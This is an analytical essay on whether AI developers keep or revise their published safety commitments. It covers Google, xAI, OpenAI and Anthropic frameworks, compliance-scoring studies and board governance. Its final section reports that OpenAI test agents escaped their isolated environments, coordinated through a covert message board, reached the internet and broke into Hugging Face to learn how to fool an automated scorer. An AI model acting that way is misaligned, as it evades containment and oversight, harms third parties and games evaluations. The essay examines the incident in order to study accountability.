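Less than a year later, Google was in a similar argument over a different model. On 12 February 2026, it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

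A score that more than doubles is surely a material increase. But in the clause Gallagher quotes, Google promised to evaluate, and it says it did. Her evidence is that Google published no new evaluation, which doesn't show that it failed to do one. If Google is telling the truth, it kept its promise, but nobody outside the company can check.

### Promises with a date or a number in them

The clearest breaches involve promises that leave little to interpret. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by a set deadline, and anyone can check whether they did. Six signatories had still published none when Stelling and colleagues carried out their assessment: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. This is good evidence that companies break safety promises, but not that the leading ones do, since OpenAI,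 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published theirs.

xAI provides a better example for critics of the larger developers. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher writes that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably more likely when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. That is a good reason for a limit to cover coding models, but whether xAI breached its limit depends on whether the framework exempted them. If it didn't, the release was a very clear breach.

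The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model from February 2026, is a harder case. OpenAI classified the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Critics read the company's Preparedness Framework as requiring models with that classification to have safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that the measures it had taken might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was unambiguous.

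If a company may act first and then decide what its own ambiguous promise meant, it can avoid almost any accusation of breach. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. OpenAI would lose under that rule, but as Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

### Scoring the White House commitments

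Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure how often companies keep their promises, which individual cases can't show. They covered all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024, and divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For instance, they split the commitment on model weights into three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it.

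For each company and indicator, the researchers looked for documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 if these documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not or if none were found. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole team then discussed the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

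The mean score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 39%. Wang and colleagues give a mean of 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the text of the abridged version published in conference proceedings, so the figure is accurate to within a point or two.

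Companies did worst on securing model weights, with a mean of 17% and 11 of the 16 at zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about 53%:

16.7% × 16 ÷ 5 ≈ 53.3%

It is possible to go further. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 66.7%, or two of the three indicators. The remaining two companies, Google and Amazon, must then have had one each, which makes eight points out of a possible 48. (The conference text also gives a mean of 22.9% for this commitment, but that can't be right. With 11 companies at zero and none at full marks, the highest possible mean is 20.8%.)

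A zero means that the researchers could not find a company's own account of its practice, so it does not show that the 11 companies left their models unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything about what they had done, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company could satisfy the others without providing public evidence. Several of the 11 also largely do not develop models and may have had few weights to protect. The researchers think it fair to judge companies this way because the promises were so public. That is a reasonable argument for more disclosure, but the scores still don't show how many promises were broken.

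The scores can be too high as well as too low. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Companies also received credit for steps towards a commitment even where they did other things that undermined it.

The most striking example is OpenAI, which came top in a study that covered the whole time its Superalignment team existed. OpenAI also faces the best-known accusation of breaking a safety promise, over its pledge of compute to that team. Kahn's reporting could not have lowered the company's score, because the pledge wasn't one of the White House commitments and the scoring rule excluded press reports.

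A score of zero comes closer to showing a breach on public reporting than on other commitments, because here companies promised to publish. A company that promised to report its model's limitations and published no such report has broken that commitment. Even OpenAI missed two of the seven public reporting indicators, those on limitations and appropriate uses. But the scorers had to judge whether a company had published enough, so a zero might mean an inadequate report rather than no report.

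### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI published an evaluation of newer promises, assessing the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%. One researcher scored the first three headings and another the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

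Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere had the lowest score, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by adopting clauses that others in the industry had already written. The researchers accept that the standard is demanding. It would be surprising if a field this young matched aviation. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

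These scores measure what the companies promised. Stelling and colleagues took each framework at face value and did not examine how the companies behaved, so a company that ignored its own detailed framework would score well, while one with careful practices would score badly if its framework was short. They write that outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent audits.

The evaluation is still useful for judging breaches because it shows how little in the frameworks is definite enough to break. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measure attached. For the most important decisions, such as pausing development, most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that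 promise without pausing.

This makes it hard to compare companies by their number of alleged breaches, since a longer list might reflect worse conduct or only clearer promises. The company with the most specific framework gives critics the most to check, while a company that wrote almost nothing is nearly impossible to catch. Critics could accuse xAI over its honesty test because it had published a number.

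Newer work has not filled the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessment of developers' compliance with their frameworks as limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to assessing what companies do. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

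But the panel graded safety practices, and a company can have poor practices without having promised better ones. DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F, and the institute urged both to publish a safety framework. Mistral had promised one at Seoul, but DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it broke no promise on this point.

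## When a company weakens its own policy

A company can also get out of a safety promise by revising it. In a revision, whoever has authority to change the commitment does so before the company does what it would have forbidden. This is not a breach, because the old promise is no longer in force when the company acts. If the directors approve the change, nobody has defied the board either. Yet the company is now free to do something it had promised not to do. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is a good test case for judging such changes.

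### From a duty to pause to a duty with conditions

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. ASL-2 applied to the models available at the time and ASL-3 to the next level of danger. The company committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the matching safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, describes the original commitment similarly. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

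In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that other developers' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose a catastrophic risk. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

By May 2025 the exception was wider and no longer required a rogue state's involvement or consultation with governments. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required the company to pause training if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place. But Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own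 contribution to the risk would then be small. It would still have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its ASL-3 protections, for example. For more dangerous models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but it says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A duty to delay survives in an appendix, for two situations:

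- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

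"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Suppose Anthropic has such a model and can't show that it is safe, while a careless rival is two months behind. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to pause. Under version 3.0 it would not have to, because it has no clear lead and its rival is not careful. A pause would also hurt Anthropic most in this situation, since the rival would overtake it.

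The effect of uncertainty has also changed. It used to favour caution, and in one case it now favours carrying on. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. Under the new appendix, if Anthropic can't tell whether it is ahead of its competitors, it has no duty to delay on the ground of its lead. The two rules deal with different kinds of uncertainty, since the first is about the model and the second is about competitors.

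Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company states that it "would strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover. Like similar phrases in other companies' frameworks, this does not oblige it to pause.

Version 3.0 requires more disclosure from Anthropic. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete text and publish an assessment. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

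### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that the danger thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory trials finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded few people.

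Anthropic's second reason was that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Its third was that one company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

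All three rest on an argument about collective action. If careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast the field moves, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It also said it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

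### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect Anthropic's mission independently of the company's management. It can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors through a special class of shares, Class T. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this power grew in stages, based on time and how much money Anthropic had raised. The trustees also have some control over their own membership. Anthropic reports that the trust itself appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

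The trust has much less formal power over the safety policy. Under the rule in force when Anthropic adopted version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of implementing the policy, proposed changes. The board approved them "in consultation with" the trust, so the trustees had no veto. They could try to influence the policy by choosing different directors, but this is a slow and drastic way to object to one document.

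Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 mentions neither the trust nor the board, and the policy contains only the general rule on approval. Neither document shows what the trustees advised or whether any director objected. The trustees may have welcomed the change, since people devoted to the mission could accept the argument about careless rivals, or they may have opposed it and lost. Without a record, we can learn very little from the episode about whether the trust works.

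The new policy did give the trustees a veto in one important case. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models make its own additional risk small, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. Under version 2.2, the board only had to consult the trust before lowering safeguards on the same ground. Executives can weaken the veto, because they approve the report first and have a good deal of influence over whether this argument appears to play a major role in it. In April 2026, the trust also gained the right to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

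### The competitor clause in OpenAI's framework

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards for a dangerous capability if another developer has produced a model with that capability without comparable protections. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without such safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line had drawn criticism.

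The full clause is stricter than that line. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The clause could still lead to a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose we could score safeguards out of 100, and OpenAI required 80 when a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards that scored 30. OpenAI could drop to 31 and remain more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this. That condition is easiest to meet when the rival's safeguards are weakest, because weaker safeguards at OpenAI add less to the total danger if anyone can already get dangerous help from the rival's model.

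On paper, OpenAI's clause is tighter in some respects than Anthropic's new appendix. OpenAI has to establish that a rival's safeguards are worse before it can relax its own, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay can lapse because it has no significant lead. But a strict exception adds little if the framework's main requirements are loose. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by examining which actions the framework demands and which it merely encourages or allows. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one, but objected that OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

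OpenAI could use the clause without breaking or revising its policy, because the policy already allows for it. This helps anyone deciding how much to trust the policy, because they can see the exception in advance. The same version of the framework also weakened the policy in a more ordinary way, by removing persuasion from the list of dangerous capabilities that OpenAI must test for. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and often needed solutions from society as a whole.

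### Does a promise that can change bind anyone?

The argument against revision is that a promise to pause matters only when the company would rather continue. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, it never restrained the company. On this view, Anthropic's 2023 commitment was a forecast of what it would want to do later, and outsiders who relied on it were mistaken.

Anthropic's safety policy seems to have influenced the company while compliance was affordable. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. This is the company's assessment of itself, but the safeguards exist. Anthropic changed the policy when it expected compliance to become very expensive, so the commitment had some value, but less than its wording suggested.

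Defenders of revision reply that nobody in 2023 could have written good rules for the models of 2026, and that a company that can't amend a bad rule will either break it quietly or follow it without benefit. Anthropic's experience gives them some support. In October 2024 it admitted several small departures from its first policy, including a set of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had encouraged rushed testing. A critic could object that the company relaxed a deadline it had missed, but it disclosed both the delay and the extension, and testing well every six months may well be safer than testing poorly every three.

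A company can also revise its policy to make it stricter. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in August OpenAI found early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a new monitoring system that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI said it would revise its framework to include such safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. It would be unreasonable to hold OpenAI to its 2025 text on the principle that promises should never change.

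How well this reply defends version 3.0 depends on which of Anthropic's reasons were new. The difficulty of meeting the highest safeguards was not new. Anthropic says it recognised this when it wrote the original policy, which called for a pause in that case. The ambiguity of test results was a discovery, but version 2.2 already required caution when results were ambiguous. The strongest new evidence is that governments had mostly not stepped in, although Anthropic had hoped they would by the time its models became this dangerous. That could justify a different policy, since pausing alone does less good if nobody else is going to stop. But it also means that the original promise depended on a hope that governments would act, and the commitment to pause did not include that condition.

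### Four tests for a revision

The openness of a revision counts in its favour, but a company can be perfectly open about abandoning a promise because it has become inconvenient. Whatever the new state laws may require, four tests would help outsiders to tell a defensible revision from a convenient one:

- Notice: could outsiders read the new text, with the changes marked, before it took effect?
- Reasons: did the company explain what it had learned since it made the promise?
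- Timing: would the old text have restrained a model that the company was about to train or release?
- Approval: did someone independent of the executives agree, with the power to refuse?

Anthropic gave too little notice of version 3.0, announcing it on the day it took effect. Under version 2.2, the company had promised to update the public text before any change took effect. If Anthropic kept that promise, it did so by a few hours at most. The new version permits publication on the effective date. Anthropic's log links to marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates but not for this one. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might be unreadable, but readers could follow a list of the promises Anthropic had dropped.

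It does much better on reasons. Anthropic's explanation is long and specific, and includes admissions that do the company no favours.

The timing of the rewrite looks suspicious but is harder to judge. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would not by itself have forced a pause, because version 2.2 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already introduced, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. The higher thresholds called for ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had never fully defined. Anthropic therefore changed the policy when the more demanding commitments were close to applying but, by its own assessment, did not yet apply.

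An earlier and much smaller change looks worse on this test. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with continuing access to the systems that process model weights. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into use the same month. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. The argument is reasonable, but the company made it just as it was about to have to meet the stricter standard.

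Bad timing alone doesn't prove that a company weakened a rule in bad faith, because a company learns most about a rule when it is about to apply it. A company could avoid much of the suspicion by keeping the old rules for any model already in training and applying the weaker ones only to later models.

Version 3.0 only partly passes the test on approval. The board, which included or could include directors chosen by the trust, had to agree, but the trustees themselves had only a right to advise. Anthropic has already accepted that the trustees should have a veto over some Risk Reports. It could extend that veto to any change that weakens the policy, and publish how the trustees voted.

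## Whether the two failures are one

If Anthropic's trustees could veto changes to its safety policy, the company's executives would presumably find it harder to weaken. It is tempting to generalise from this and conclude that a company's board and its promises stand or fall together. The argument has three steps:

1. Commercial pressure makes boards give way, and it also makes companies break their safety promises.
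2. A board that cannot restrain the chief executive cannot enforce a safety policy either.
3. So a company that suffers one failure will probably suffer the other.

If this is right, lawmakers can treat the two as one problem, and a remedy for either should help with both.

### Commercial pressure

Money clearly matters in both failures. Altman told the court in *Musk v. Altman* that a for-profit structure was the only way for OpenAI to raise the money it needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That structure brought in the investors and employee shareholders whose interests conflicted with the board's actions in November 2023. On safety commitments, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that when one developer weakens its safety standards, the market encourages the others to follow, because rivals that spend less on safety can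 undercut those that spend more. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy.

But a cause that acts on every developer can't tell us which of them will fail. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that half of all developers are under heavy pressure and half under light pressure. Under heavy pressure, a board fails with a probability of 60%, and a company breaks a promise with a probability of 60%. Under light pressure, both probabilities are 20%. Neither failure causes the other. If we know nothing about a company's board, the chance that the company breaks a promise is 40%. If we learn that its board has failed, the chance rises to 50%:

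(0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = 0.5

The chance of a broken promise rises when a board has failed because the company is then more likely to be one of those under heavy pressure. If every developer is under heavy pressure, which is roughly how Toner described the race between them, the chance is 60% whether or not the board has failed. One failure is therefore less useful for predicting the other when the pressure is spread more evenly across companies.

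Pressure does seem to vary between companies. Google can pay for its models out of its advertising business, while OpenAI has to keep persuading investors. So a failed board should make us somewhat more suspicious of a company's promises. In the example, though, even a threefold difference in the risk of each failure moved the estimate by only ten percentage points.

People also fight over control as well as money. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk testified AI had to stay out of the hands of anyone trying to profit from it. OpenAI countered that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it. If OpenAI is right, a founder's wish to be in charge can strain a company's governance with or without a profit motive. Some broken promises, such as the tests Anthropic finished three days late, also hardly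 need a commercial explanation. Commercial pressure probably contributes to both failures, but that does not make them the same failure.

### What a board adds to a safety policy

The policies offer some support for the second step. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that oversight is a recurring feature. Companies say they intend to set up internal and external mechanisms to make sure they carry out their policies properly. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee is one of these mechanisms.

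However, the board is the last step of a safety framework and matters only if the executives have already decided wrongly. A company with a powerless board can keep its safety policy for years if its chief executive wants to.

The obvious reply is that a promise is most useful when the chief executive would prefer to break it, and a weak board is no help then. Rost's account of accountability strengthens this reply. It has three conditions, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone can observe what the company does, someone can make it justify its conduct, and someone can impose consequences. A strong board could do much of this from the inside by demanding test results, questioning executives and dismissing them if necessary. If the board is weak and the promise is voluntary, nobody else has to step in. Rost therefore judges that voluntary commitments fail on accountability,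 and also on resilience, because nothing outside the company takes over when its internal governance breaks down.

Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings and offers the patterns in them as hypotheses. Still, this part of the argument seems right. It supports a narrower version of the second step, which is that a weak board removes a safeguard when executives want to break a voluntary promise.

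The narrower version leaves out a good deal, because some safety duties are no longer voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act, while the company still uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. A regulator can enforce a legal duty even if the directors do nothing.

Problems can also start below the board. According to Khaleej Times, Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, set executives against one another, and undermined her as head of technology. If that is accurate, he weakened the managers who had to make release reviews work day to day, and even a board able to dismiss him might not have noticed.

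### Companies that their founders control

Meta and xAI are a useful test because their directors have little power to lose. Zuckerberg controls Meta's board. Musk founded xAI, which is now part of his company SpaceX, and it is hard to imagine its directors overruling him on a safety question.

If a company needed a strong board to enforce a safety policy, these two companies should be the worst at keeping their promises. xAI's record fits, with its late framework, its missing model card for Grok 4 and the disputed breach of its own limit on dishonesty. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer has since sued xAI in California, claiming that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot. No court appears to have tested his claim. If it is true, xAI's staff were in no better position than its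 directors to restrain management.

Meta fits less well, because it published a safety framework as it had promised at Seoul, and nobody has documented a breach there as clear as the one alleged against xAI. Two companies are too few to support a general rule, but the contrast suggests that founder control makes a promise depend on one person. A founder whom nobody can dismiss is free to keep an expensive promise that ordinary shareholders would have forced the company to drop, or to abandon it quickly. A powerless board therefore makes it harder to predict whether a company will keep its word, without necessarily making a breach likely.

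Founder control also shows that the two failures are not the same. If xAI broke its promise about honesty, it did so without a board governance failure, because that kind of failure is impossible in a company its founder controls.

### Sorting the cases

If the third step is correct, the two failures should occur together. The table sorts the cases by whether the board's check on the executives held and whether the company kept its commitments. It leaves out Meta and xAI, whose boards had no such check, and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which was a revision.

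| | Commitments kept | Commitments broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Board check holds, or nobody has tested it** | Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025. | Anthropic finished a set of tests three days after its own deadline; Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework; Google arguably reported on Gemini 2.5 Pro too late. |
| **Board check fails** | OpenAI's directors could not make Altman's dismissal hold, and nobody showed that the company had broken a public safety promise at the time. | OpenAI gave its Superalignment team far less computing power than the team expected, arguably breaking a public pledge. |

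The boards in the top row get too much credit. We can see a board fail when it confronts an executive and loses, but a board that never confronts anyone looks the same from outside whether it is strong or weak. Anthropic's trustees have not publicly fought its management, so the company is in the top row only because there is no evidence against it.

Both failures occur in one case, which is disputed, but it is the best evidence for joining the two claims. Most of Kahn's sources said that the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal. One explanation is that executives felt free to neglect the pledge once the old board had gone. Another is that Sutskever, who co-led the team, had voted to dismiss Altman and lost, so his team no longer had a powerful advocate. If the second is right, the shortage worsened because of the company's internal politics,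 and the board's weakness mattered less. Neither explanation fits the account of the one source who thought the shortage existed from the start.

OpenAI's next step after the crisis also complicates the prediction. In December 2023, a month after the directors gave way, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which contained its most detailed safety promises. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) cited that framework as part of its progress on its voluntary commitments. A company may most need impressive promises when its oversight has just collapsed, but OpenAI did not break a commitment by making new ones.

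The table shows that each failure can occur without the other. It is still an open question whether they occur together more often than they would by chance, because there are too few cases to calculate a reliable correlation and most of them became public because something went wrong.

### GPT-4 in India

The release of GPT-4 in India, one of the old board's warning signs about Altman, may have involved both failures. According to testimony at the 2026 trial, Microsoft released the model there without a review by OpenAI's deployment safety board.

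If the testimony is right, somebody bypassed a safety process, but this probably did not break a public commitment. An internal rule required the review. GPT-4 reached the general public in March 2023, and if the Indian release came around then or earlier, OpenAI had not yet joined the White House commitments of July 2023. A company that ignores its internal rules may well ignore its public commitments later, but outsiders can only hold it to what it has told them.

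Whether the incident was a board governance failure depends on what OpenAI's executives knew and what they passed on. There are at least three possibilities:

- The executives knew about the release and kept it from the directors. The board then lacked information because the people it was supposed to oversee had withheld it.
- The executives did not know either. OpenAI had then lost track of what its partner was doing with its technology, and complete honesty with the directors would not have helped.
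- The directors heard about the release promptly and let it pass. At worst they then made a bad decision, which is not a governance failure.

The directors' later complaints about Altman's candour point towards the first possibility. But they are one side's account, and Altman denies having been dishonest.

Microsoft's role makes the case harder still. OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive, but they had no authority over Microsoft's managers. Even a well-informed and united board could have stopped the release only through OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. A law that made OpenAI's directors more independent would not have given them more control over the release, but a contract that prohibited Microsoft from releasing a model before OpenAI had reviewed it might have.

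In this incident, both failures seem to come down to the same missing fact. The company skipped a safety step, and the people meant to protect the public interest didn't learn of it in time to act. Someone could fairly argue that this pattern matters more than the details, and that the failures are therefore one. But directors could have received a full report on the release and still been unable to prevent the next one, and the safety board could have reviewed the model without anyone telling the directors.

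### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 incident is much better documented. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult cybersecurity problems. It ran them as agents, meaning copies of a model that work through long tasks without supervision. The agents ran in isolated computing environments, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

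METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two organisations identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

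Commentators soon treated the incident as evidence for both claims. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, called it a "foreseeable governance failure" and took it to show the limits of voluntary risk management. Branch argued that OpenAI chose to build such a model, run the test and reduce the safeguards, and that these choices "presumably landed on Altman's desk". That may be right, but it is a guess, and one would need to know who made the decisions to blame the company's governance.

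By OpenAI's account, a warning sign seen by some of its staff did not reach the leaders who later needed it. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They fixed the faults they had found and allowed the tests to resume. The intrusion at Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed a breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible.

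OpenAI's executives could not have told the directors about the attack while it was happening, because they didn't know about it themselves. In 2023, by contrast, the complaint was that Altman knew things and kept them from the board. Even an entirely independent board can miss an attack if the company does not monitor its own models. The May warning is more relevant to the board, since somebody at OpenAI had the information by then, but it seems that one group of employees did not pass the warning on to another. Having safety staff report directly to the directors might have helped, if the staff who saw the activity had recognised its importance.

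The outside investigation could not show what the directors knew. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the May warning and the response of 5 July. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's technical report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. A reader therefore can't tell whether any director had asked how well the company isolated its agents, or what the answer was.

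The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper was right, a change in July can't explain why a warning in May went no further.

A broken promise is also difficult to establish. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with "High" capability, but required them during development only if the model reached the more dangerous "Critical" level. The model that drove the attack was for internal research and still being tested, so on a natural reading the rule for High models did not apply. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, wrongly describes OpenAI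 as having "released" an experimental model in July. The error matters because the framework imposed much weaker duties before release.

Critics could more persuasively argue that a model able to break into another company's systems without human direction had reached the Critical level, whatever OpenAI believed at the time. The framework's wording partly supports this, since the duty arises when a model under development "reaches" the threshold, not when OpenAI concludes that it has. OpenAI could answer that it can discover how dangerous a model is only by testing it, and that full safeguards would hide the abilities it was trying to measure. This is a reasonable defence of reducing the model's safeguards, but a poor defence of weak containment. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on whether the model met the framework's definition of Critical, and no outside body was responsible for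 deciding that.

OpenAI's later changes suggest that its promise about High models had a gap. Under the old framework, the company could have kept that promise fully and still had this accident. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI was introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in a model's development. By November it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

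Engineering errors explain much of what happened. A shared internal service gave the agents a route to one another and to the internet, and OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the tests. The tests were also a poor fit for agents that rarely gave up on a task. The 898 ExploitGym problems included 198 (about 22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The attack was useless even for cheating, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

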